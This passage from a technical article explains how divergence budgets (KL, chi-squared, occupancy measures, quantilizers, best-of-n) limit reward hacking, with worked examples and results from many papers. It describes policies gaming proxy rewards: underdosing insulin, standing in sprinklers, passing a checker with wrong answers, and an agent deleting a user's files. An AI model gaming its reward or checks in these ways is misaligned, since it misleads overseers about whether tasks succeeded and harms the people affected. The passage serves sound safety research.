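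The divergence over a whole episode is at least as large as the divergence in anything the episode determines, such as a patient's final glucose level. A limit on the total across steps therefore also limits how far outcomes can shift, but a limit on the average per step does not, because it permits a larger total in a longer task.

### Slightly smaller doses of insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the policy sets the insulin doses. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. One trained policy had almost the same action probabilities as the base policy and was only somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin. Yet its patients' typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range.

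A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the base policy's doses vary randomly around the right amount with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and a new policy gives 0.1 units less on average. The divergence at each step is 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats, and nobody could spot the difference from a few doses. After 1,000 doses the patient has received 100 units too little on average, while random variation under the base policy amounts to about 32 units. The base policy would leave a patient that short in about one run in 1,300. The whole-episode divergence is 5 nats. (A real controller would respond to rising glucose by increasing later doses, which would reduce the shortfall.)

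### Measuring where the agent spends its time

An *occupancy measure* records how often a policy visits each state, or takes each action in each state, over a whole task. With discounting, it is

occupancy(s, a) = (1 − gamma) × sum over t of gamma^t × P( state s and action a at step t )

The factor 1 − gamma makes the occupancies sum to one. A policy's mean reward per step, discounted in the same way, is the sum over all state-action pairs of occupancy times reward.

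The one-step bound on the true reward therefore also holds for tasks with many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove the same inequality for this case. They calculate the correlation and standard deviations under the base policy's occupancy measure, and the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures.

The new policy must never take an action that the base policy never takes in the same state. If both rewards depend only on the state, the bound also holds for occupancies of states alone.

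In the insulin simulator, an occupancy measure can detect the shift in glucose levels directly, because it compares how often the agent is in each state. It also avoids a problem with chi-squared divergence over long sequences, where the probability ratios multiply from step to step. The divergence between occupancy measures need not grow in this way unless the state contains the whole history. However, an occupancy measure ignores the order of events. If borrowing money is acceptable only when repayment follows, for example, the state has to record the debt.

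### Why a penalty on action probabilities gives no guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on the divergence between the learned and base policies' action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. The result covers any penalty that is a fixed, increasing function of the discounted average of this divergence per step, where the divergence can be KL, chi-squared or any other in a broad family. For any such penalty and any correlation r between 0 and 1, there is a task in which some policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised proxy but has a lower true reward.

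The construction has four states. In the first, the true reward and the proxy are both +1 at every step, and in the second both are −1. The agent can't leave either of these states. In the third, the true reward is +1 and the proxy is −1, and in the fourth these values are swapped. The agent can move from the third state to the fourth, but not back.

With r = 0.5 and gamma = 0.99, suppose the base policy leaves the third state with probability 1 per cent per step and a new policy leaves with probability 2 per cent. Leaving earlier raises the mean proxy reward by 0.083 and lowers the mean true reward by the same amount. The average KL divergence per step is only 0.00033 nats, so a KL penalty would need a beta of about 250 to outweigh the gain in proxy reward. If gamma is 0.999 and both leaving probabilities are a tenth as large, beta has to be about 2,600. The agent collects the extra proxy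 reward at every step after it leaves the third state, but it incurs the KL penalty only while it is still there.

The occupancy bound does detect the problem. The new policy spends a third more time in the fourth state than the base policy does, which gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.028 between the state occupancies and a bound of −0.12. Maximising the bound would therefore favour the base policy over this one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a tighter version. With gains in standard deviations, it is

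true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √( chi-squared − (proxy gain)² )

In this example it gives −0.083, exactly the loss that occurs.

The theorem doesn't rule out a hard limit on the *sum* of the KL divergences. In both versions of the example, the discounted sum is about 0.03 nats, so a limit of 0.01 nats would exclude the harmful policy however long the task lasts. The KL divergence between the occupancy measures cannot exceed that sum, so limiting the sum can contain the damage, although it doesn't guarantee that the true reward will improve.

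### Estimating the divergence with a second network

An algorithm can use the two policies' outputs to calculate the divergence between their action probabilities at each step. Occupancies are harder to calculate because they depend on how the environment responds. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two policies' occupancies with a *discriminator*, a neural network trained to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. If the discriminator is trained perfectly on equal numbers of pairs from each policy, its output d(s, a) is the logarithm of this ratio.

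The method, *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO), repeatedly runs both policies to collect episodes, updates the discriminator on those episodes, subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward of each state-action pair, and trains the policy on the adjusted reward with PPO. For KL, the penalty is a coefficient times d. For the square root of chi-squared, it is the coefficient times exp(d), divided by the current estimate of √(chi-squared).

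Because exp(d) can become very large, the team capped the penalty and dropped the top and bottom 1 per cent of values when estimating chi-squared. Training failed when they removed the cap. In the glucose simulator, where they could compare the discriminator's output with the correct log ratio, the two agreed well.

A discriminator that learns too slowly can miss the states where the proxy fails. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports that the original implementation updated the discriminator only a few times per round, and that the resulting policies still visited states the base policy never reached. More discriminator training greatly reduced those visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator flagged no such states for any policy, but it may have failed to detect rare ones.

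### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared limits on actions and on occupancies in five environments:

- In the traffic simulator, the base policy imitated a standard model of human driving.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy set the level of lockdown and the proxy left out the political cost. The base policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used.
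- In the glucose simulator, the base policy imitated a standard insulin controller.
- In the chat task, a 70-million-parameter reward model was the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one stood in for the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every tomato looked watered. The base policy had learned from the true reward and then took a random action 10 per cent of the time.

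They trained every combination with five random seeds. In the four simulators, they tried seven penalty strengths for chi-squared and 13 or 14 for KL. For chat, they tried nine for each penalty. The table gives each method's median true reward at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat | Tomatoes |
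|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
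| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a limit did worse than the base policy in every environment. In the glucose simulator, both limits on actions also did worse than the base policy, while both limits on state-action occupancy achieved most of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, limits on actions made no real difference. Limits on occupancy helped, but still fell far short of training on the true reward.

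Chi-squared on occupancies was not always best. KL on state occupancy gave the best result in the pandemic simulator. In traffic, chi-squared on state occupancy barely improved on the base policy and did clearly worse than either limit on actions. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is largest in the tomato world, but the table somewhat overstates it, because the paper's full results include a median of 7.32 for KL on state-action occupancy at a different strength. Two of the limited policies also scored higher than the last row in the tomato world, so that row is not a true upper limit.

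For chat, GPT-4o-mini also compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's. With chi-squared, the trained models won between 52 and 54 per cent of comparisons across the five seeds. With KL, four seeds did about as well, but the fifth led to reward hacking and a win rate of only 12 per cent.

These figures depend on choosing the penalty strength that gives the highest true reward, which a designer usually cannot measure. In the traffic task, the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy gave a true reward of −1.15 at its best strength but −54.35 at a quarter of that strength. Too strong a penalty was also risky. In the glucose simulator, five times the best strength gave −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6, even though a very strong penalty should return the base policy.

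A limit on occupancy also restricts good changes. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four grid worlds. For each of ten seeds, they compared a safe base policy, a policy that hacked the proxy and a policy trained on the true reward, and checked whether any penalty strength would rank the true-reward policy highest. In their version of the tomato task, no strength did so with a KL penalty, and a chi-squared penalty could do so for at most three of the ten seeds. In another task, no strength worked for any seed with either divergence. The true-reward policy was too far from the base policy, so a penalty strong enough to stop the hack also stopped the improvement.

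This test considers only three policies, and a smaller improvement might still be possible. The base policies also differed. In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the tomato robot already behaved well apart from its random actions, whereas Opryshko and colleagues used a policy trained for a while in a version of the task without the exploit. A limit on occupancy works best when the desired behaviour mostly involves states the base policy already visits.

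### Chatbots and agents that use tools

In chatbot training, it mostly doesn't matter whether the limit applies to actions or occupancies. Each episode has one state, the prompt, and one action, the complete answer, so the two policies always face the same prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the divergence between occupancies then equals the average divergence between answers, for KL, chi-squared and the other divergences in the same family.

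For KL, the result also holds when each token is a separate action. The state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it, so the divergence between occupancies equals the discounted sum of the per-token divergences. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens would break the equivalence.

An agent that uses tools also receives search results, error messages and replies from other people. The chain rule still holds for the full transcript, because the tools' responses cancel in the probability ratio. But many different transcripts can leave the same files on a computer or the same balance in a bank account, and the harm usually depends on these outcomes.

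*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) divides the KL divergence of an agent's output into two parts. The first is the divergence in how the outputs change the environment's state, and the second is the average divergence in wording among outputs that cause the same change. The total is therefore never smaller than the first part, but most of it may come from harmless changes in wording.

Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens before each command. A slight change of style, at 0.02 nats per token, adds 10 nats of divergence from the base policy per command. Raising the probability of deleting the user's files from one in 1,000 to one in ten adds only 0.37 nats, and deleting them every time adds 6.9. A limit high enough to allow the new style could also allow the deletion. A separate limit on commands would make it possible to restrict the deletion without restricting the style.

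Much recent work on training language-model agents limits only the size of each update, as a trust region does. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer for up to 50 steps and penalizes KL divergence from the policy that collected the latest episodes, with a beta of 0.02. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the penalty for distance from a fixed reference model and reports comparable performance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that other recent projects have also left out this penalty.

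Research on these per-update limits has nevertheless had to deal with accumulation over many steps. Li and colleagues consider a 4,096-token answer with at most 0.0001 nats of divergence at any token. The standard bound on the error in predicting an update's effect is 1,677, even though the reward cannot exceed 1. If the divergence over the whole answer is also only 0.01 nats, their tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, which is still too large to guarantee anything. They propose ignoring an entire answer during training if any token exceeds the limit.

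*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sets tighter limits early in an answer, because an early change affects everything after it. It also adds a cumulative budget for the tokens so far. For teams of agents, *TeamTR* (2026) uses a limit on the average divergence per token to bound the shift in occupancy. A designer could adapt either approach to a fixed base policy.

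A limit on occupancy may hinder such agents. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that the gains from training come mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, not from consistently better single steps. An agent that recovers from errors will reach states that its base policy rarely reaches, and a discriminator cannot distinguish new states reached through success from those reached through an exploit.

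### Quantilizers for many-step tasks

The cap on probability ratios that defines a quantilizer can also apply to occupancies. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2018) completes a method for this, called *quantilal control*. The method assumes that each state may carry a hidden penalty, never a hidden benefit, and that the designer knows only an upper limit, eta, on the average penalty under the base policy. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

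As with an ordinary quantilizer, the largest ratio determines the worst case, so the agent maximises

mean proxy reward − eta × largest ratio of new occupancy to base occupancy

If the average hidden penalty under the base policy is 0.02 per step and no state's occupancy rises more than tenfold, the new policy's average penalty is at most 0.2 per step. This bound holds however many decisions the agent makes. If the agent quantilizes each decision separately, however, the ratios for each decision multiply.

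The agent may have to pass through bad states to reach good ones, so it can't just sample from the top fraction of states. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can find the best policy. With the usual form of discounting, that policy needs only the current state to choose an action, although the choice may have to be random. Kosoy proves that an algorithm can compute this policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

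The guarantee can be too weak to prevent hacking. In the four-state example, the proxy overrates the fourth state by 2, which gives an average hidden penalty of 0.25 under the base policy. Leaving the third state sooner raises the proxy reward by 0.083, but the deduction for the higher occupancy ratio also rises by 0.083. The objective therefore has the same value for the base policy and the harmful one, and any underestimate of eta would make the harmful one score higher.

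Quantilal control also requires a complete list of states and the probability of every transition between them. These are easy to provide for a small grid world, but an agent with access to a computer's files has far too many states to list. A designer would have to group them and estimate the occupancy of each group from samples.

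## Setting the size of the budget

Designers have to choose a budget size whichever distance they use, and whether it covers one answer or a whole episode. For KL divergence, information theory limits how much harm and how much reward a budget of a given size can allow. Designers have to measure which budget works best within those limits, and the result varies widely between tasks.

### What one nat permits

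Suppose the base policy does something harmful with probability p, and the budget is b nats. To find the highest probability q that the new policy can give to this harm, we can sort all outputs into two groups, harmful and harmless. Each policy then becomes a weighted coin that lands on "harmful" with probability q or p. Merging outputs like this can only lower the KL divergence (a result called the data-processing inequality), so the divergence between the two coins cannot exceed the budget:

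q × log( q/p ) + (1 − q) × log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ b

The largest q that satisfies this is the bound. No tighter bound exists, because a policy can reach this one by multiplying the probability of every harmful output by q/p and scaling down the other outputs' probabilities evenly.

Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes 13.8 nats, but one nat is enough to raise its probability to 9.5 per cent. With that budget, a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could go from about one harmful conversation daily to 95,000.

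| Budget (nats) | Base probability 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |

An event's rarity under the base policy gives little protection under a KL budget. With a budget of one nat, the trained policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to as much as 9.5 per cent, and that of a one-in-a-billion event to as much as 5.9 per cent. A cap on the probability ratio, as with quantilizers, is much stricter. A cap of e (about 2.72) also keeps the KL divergence to at most one nat, but it keeps the probability of the one-in-a-million event below three in a million.

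A designer can also choose a tolerable risk first and calculate the budget from it. Keeping a one-in-a-million event below one in 1,000 requires a KL budget of only 0.006 nats, and keeping it below one in 100,000 requires 0.000014 nats. Budgets that small leave almost no room for training, so a budget of ordinary size can't be the only protection against a rare disaster that the proxy rewards.

Training usually averages the divergence over prompts, so an average of one nat permits 100 nats on one per cent of the prompts and none on the rest. The bound still holds for the event's overall probability, but it does not limit the probability on any particular prompt.

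### The amount of change and its direction

The bound describes the worst policy within the budget. Whether training moves toward that policy or a better one depends on the reward, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows for tasks with an automatic checker. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an answer earns 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. An accepted error, which the paper calls a hack, is a wrong answer that passes the check, such as a program that passes its tests but fails on other inputs.

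They use a simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in the probability of a hack to √(KL/2). This bound is nearly exact for common hacks. If the base policy hacks 30 per cent of the time, a budget of 0.1 nats allows at most 52 per cent by Pinsker's inequality and 51 per cent by the comparison of coins. The bound is far too loose for rare hacks, since at one nat it allows a rise of 71 percentage points.

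Their main point is that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. In an experiment that illustrates this, a small language model had to replace digits in a sequence, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the check with a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from examples of which 30 per cent were correct, 30 per cent were hacks and 40 per cent failed the check.

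If the model reproduced that mixture on every prompt, a policy that gives only correct answers and one that gives only hacks would each be log(1/0.3) = 1.2 nats from it, so no KL budget could allow one and exclude the other. In the experiment, reinforcement learning raised the pass rate on test prompts to 99.4 per cent, but only 2.2 per cent of answers were correct.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the useful budget has a ceiling of log(1/pass rate), or 0.51 nats here. That is enough for a policy to pass every time by dropping its failing answers and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. A larger budget can only shift probability among answers that already pass. However, 0.51 nats would also be enough to raise the share of hacks from 30 to 79 per cent.

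Moya and colleagues also prove that we cannot tell from the training record whether the policy is moving towards correct answers or towards hacks. If we swap the labels "correct" and "hack", the checker still accepts the same answers, so the rewards, updates and KL divergence do not change. Therefore, no penalty calculated from these quantities can guarantee fewer hacks without fewer correct answers under both labellings. Extra information about correctness can distinguish the two cases. When Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2 per cent of test answers were correct.

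### How much reward a budget can buy

A budget also limits the gain in reward. If the proxy reward's tails under the base policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma, then

gain in mean proxy reward ≤ sigma × √(2 × KL)

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof. For any positive number t, the mean of t × (reward − base mean) under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the mean of exp(t × (reward − base mean)) under the base policy. (This is the earlier result that no policy's penalised reward exceeds beta × log Z, with t = 1/beta.) For tails this light, the logarithm is at most t² × sigma²/2. Dividing by t gives

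gain ≤ KL/t + t × sigma²/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 × KL)/sigma, where it equals the bound. Mroueh stresses that no better training algorithm can beat this limit, because it depends only on the reward's tails under the base policy. The limit fails for heavy-tailed rewards, as Zhang and colleagues also note.

Budgets of 0.1, 1 and 10 nats thus allow gains of at most 0.45, 1.4 and 4.5 standard deviations. If the true reward is light-tailed, it can also fall by up to 1.4 of its own standard deviations with a budget of one nat.

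Cutting the budget from 1 nat to 0.01 nats divides the largest possible gain by 10, but it divides the highest probability that the trained policy can give to an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy by about 60. A small budget is therefore a better tradeoff than a large one for someone worried mainly about rare harms.

### The cost of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It needs no training, and the designer can calculate a limit on its KL divergence in advance:

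KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, has a KL divergence from the base policy of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. To derive the formula, suppose that no two outputs tie, and let u be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below a given output. Under the base policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, its density is n × u^(n − 1), because any of the n draws can be the best and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The log ratio of the two densities is therefore log n + (n − 1) × log u. The KL divergence is the mean of this log ratio under best-of-n, and the formula follows because log u has mean −1/n.

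*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound for language models. Mroueh extends the proof to rewards that give several outputs the same score.

The three-answer example from the first section has many ties. With n = 16, 80 per cent of answers are good, 1.6 per cent are exploits, and the actual divergence is 1.42 nats. The mean true reward is 0.64, compared with 0.090 for the base policy and about −2.0 for exponential tilting at the same divergence. But with n = 1,000, 63 per cent of answers are exploits and the mean true reward falls to −5.96.

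Best-of-16 does so much better than tilting here because it also caps the probability ratio. An output can win only if it is among the n draws, so its probability can rise by at most a factor of n. This cap also gives some protection against extreme scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for heavy tails lighter than a power law, the proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a fixed power of log n.

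### Measured overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurement of how true reward changes with distance from the base policy. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

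It rose and then fell. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gain over the base policy well:

best-of-n: gain = d × ( a − c × d )

reinforcement learning: gain = d × ( a − c × log d )

The coefficients a and c depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak, and the other rows of the table follow from the formulas.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
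|---|---|---|
| Value of d at the peak | a / (2c) | exp( a/c − 1 ) |
| Gain at the peak | a² / (4c) | c × exp( a/c − 1 ) |
| Share of the peak gain at half the peak's KL | 91% | 95% |
| Share of the peak gain at twice the peak's KL | 83% | 92% |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

For example, if a = 1 and c = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. Both curves are fairly flat near their peaks, and undershooting the peak by a given factor loses less of the gain than overshooting it by the same factor. A designer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore set the budget below the best estimate of it.

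Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has less support at short distances. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, and Gao and colleagues say that it probably doesn't hold there, so it is unreliable for setting very small budgets.

Larger reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

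Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, the policy got a higher proxy reward at a given distance from the base policy, but no measurable increase in gold reward. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping early would. This suggests that the distance matters more than how a designer enforces it, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

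They also estimated, but did not test, the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh labels during training. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total gain is c × d × log k higher than in a single round covering d. By this estimate, each retrained reward model has its own budget.

### Later measurements

A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), looked for the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The reinforcement learning curve fitted well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the data don't show which formula is right.

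Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with newer and larger models to find out how the budget should depend on the amount of preference data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192.

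Their theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. With M comparisons, the gain can then be at most

sigma × √( 2 × min( KL, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the budget exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to make use of the rest. If p is 0.001, then 30,000 comparisons support about 4.1 nats and 300,000 support about 6.4. Each tenfold increase in data is worth at most another 2.3 nats. Since nobody knows p for a real task, the theory is more useful for adjusting a budget as data grows than for choosing the first one.

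The measured peaks agreed with this. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold reward and a curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The pattern also held for exponential tilting. These fits are for the height of the peak, so the rule for its location rests on the theory.

The theory also doesn't explain why true reward falls after the peak. It assumes that the best proxy gives each answer its expected true reward given the data, and a policy optimised against such a proxy cannot do worse on average than the base policy. Real reward models make systematic errors, so too large a budget is harmful as well as wasteful.

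### Finding the peak with true evaluations

The most direct way to choose a budget is to measure the true reward at several distances. A designer can save copies of the policy during training, have people rate a sample of each copy's answers to prompts not used in training, and fit one of the curves to the results. Suppose the rated gain is 0.8 standard deviations at 1 nat and 1.2 at 4 nats. The best-of-n formula then gives a − c = 0.8 and 2 × (a − 2c) = 1.2, so a = 1 and c = 0.2, and the predicted peak is at 6.25 nats. A budget of 4 nats already gives 96 per cent of the peak gain, so there is little reason to go further.

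Ratings are noisy and the true reward changes little near its peak, so a few hundred ratings can show that the true reward has collapsed but not exactly where it peaked. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two policies takes about 800 rated answers from each, if the difference is to be twice its standard error. A few hundred ratings are also unlikely to reveal a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers, so the designer should check the result against the rare-event bound.

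For best-of-n, the designer can estimate the whole curve without training anything. From a pool of N rated answers to the same prompt, the designer can calculate how often each answer would win among n drawn at random, for every n up to N, and use those frequencies to weight the average of the true ratings. Gao and colleagues used this method, which is much more precise than repeatedly drawing n answers. Aouad and colleagues reweighted a similar pool to estimate the results of exponential tilting. A pool of N answers can't represent a policy more than log N nats from the base policy, which is about 9 nats for their 8,192 answers per prompt.

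*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) turns this into an algorithm called HedgeTune. Under the paper's assumptions, the true reward has at most one peak as selection becomes stricter, both for best-of-n and for two softer versions of it. HedgeTune searches for the point where stricter selection stops raising the true reward. It needs true ratings only once, for calibration, but the designer has to recalibrate after changing the reward model or the base policy.

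### A temperature the planner can check

When a robot plans with a learned reward, how far to move from the base policy has to be settled many times a minute. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied a planner that starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations. At each step, it produces 256 noisy variations of the cloned policy's plan, scores them with a reward model trained on human preferences, and carries out the first action of their weighted average. A setting called the temperature controls the weights. When it is low, the weights strongly favour high scores, and the planner moves far from the cloned policy's plan.

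Their rule uses the chi-squared divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. The planner weights plans by how far they score above a threshold, as the best policy under a chi-squared limit does. It starts with a high temperature and lowers it until

temperature × √(chi-squared) = spread of the scorer's errors

The planner can calculate the left-hand side from its own weights. The spread on the right is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the proposed plans. An error that affects all the plans equally doesn't count because it can't change which plan scores highest. When the designer knows only the spread, this rule gives the largest guaranteed gain of any weighting of the plans. That guaranteed gain is the increase in score minus the spread times √(chi-squared), the same trade-off as in Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound. If the spread is as large as the standard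 deviation of the scores, no weighting guarantees a gain, so the planner should not search.

To estimate the spread, a person compares 100 pairs of the planner's proposals. If the scorer ranks a share s of the pairs the same way, the estimated correlation between score and true return is sin(π × (s − 0.5)), which is exact for normal distributions. The spread is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − correlation²).

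Suppose five plans score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the scorer agrees with the evaluator on 75 of 100 pairs. The correlation is then 0.71 and the standard deviation of the scores is 1.41, so the spread is 1.0. The rule gives a temperature of about 0.95, with weights of about 54, 33 and 12 per cent on the three highest-scoring plans. The mean score rises by 1.42 and √(chi-squared) is 1.05, so the guaranteed gain is 0.37. Always choosing the top plan would raise the mean score by 2, but √(chi-squared) would also be 2, so the guaranteed gain would be zero.

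Bakshi and Bose tested this on simulated robots using a version of the rule that ranked the 100 pairs by true return. The table shows the average true return. "Strong search" means standard planning at a low temperature.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Strong search | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah), crowd labels | 412 | 262 | 357 |
| Hopping, crowd labels | 502 | 356 | 539 |
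| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 504 | 840 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 216 | 852 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 436 | 959 |

The rule prevented most of the damage, but it outperformed the cloned policy alone only in the hopping task. Part of the loss comes from the planner averaging noisy plans, which lowers performance even without search. With the human drawer labels, calibration selected no search, and the drawer opened in all 50 runs, compared with none of 20 under strong search.

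Accuracy on held-out labels would not have predicted these failures. The scorer trained on human labels for the drawer task agreed with 97 per cent of held-out comparisons, the best of any scorer in the study, yet it caused the worst failure on that task. The scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels reached 88 per cent, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of just 0.07 with true return. Held-out pairs are often easier to rank than the plans a planner has to choose among, because those plans are more alike.

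The guarantee covers only the choice among plans at a single step, not a whole episode. It also depends on an independent evaluator. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With another person's rankings, it opened in all 10. Part of the problem was that both people called about 70 per cent of pairs a tie, which left only the easy ones. After a correction for ties, the drawer also opened in all 10 runs with the first person's rankings.

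### Why a budget may not transfer

Bakshi and Bose found that the best budget for the same planner varied widely between tasks. Within each task, true return roughly followed the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, peaking at about 1.4 nats for running and 1.0 for hopping. With 500 labels, any search worsened performance on the drawer and plate tasks, so the best budget was zero. In a window-opening task, more search helped throughout the range they tested.

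The right budget depends as much on the reward model as on the task. In the drawer task, a small first move from the base policy began to help at around 1,200 labels. When the robot instead used best-of-n to choose single actions, a reward model trained on 500 comparisons worsened performance on the plate task at n = 4, where the KL divergence from the base policy is at most 0.64 nats. With 2,000 comparisons, selection helped at every n tested. A budget that is safe with a well-trained reward model can therefore be far too large for a weaker one.

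A nat of KL divergence also corresponds to different amounts of optimisation under different optimisers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. They advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised, because some changes to the policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

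The best setting can also depend on the kind of error in the scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer version of best-of-n, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring candidate, on robot models choosing among 75 candidate actions. No single degree of softness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of error.

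The published curves also leave out some sources of error. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward was a model, so it could share flaws with the proxies. The curves also don't capture any difference between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues considered their policies, which were versions of GPT-3, too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

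## Judging whether the base policy is good enough to stay close to

A KL budget keeps a policy near its base policy, so the protection it gives depends on how well the base policy behaves. The base policy may perform too poorly to be worth staying near, or it may already exploit the reward. It may also almost never try the actions that would work, or act very confidently in situations its training data never covered. A designer can check for these problems before reinforcement learning starts.

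### A base policy that is too weak

When the base policy is weak, there may be no good penalty strength, because a penalty strong enough to keep the agent from exploiting errors in the proxy reward can also hold it near the base policy's poor performance. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) make this argument in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* for tasks where nobody has a competent policy to start from.

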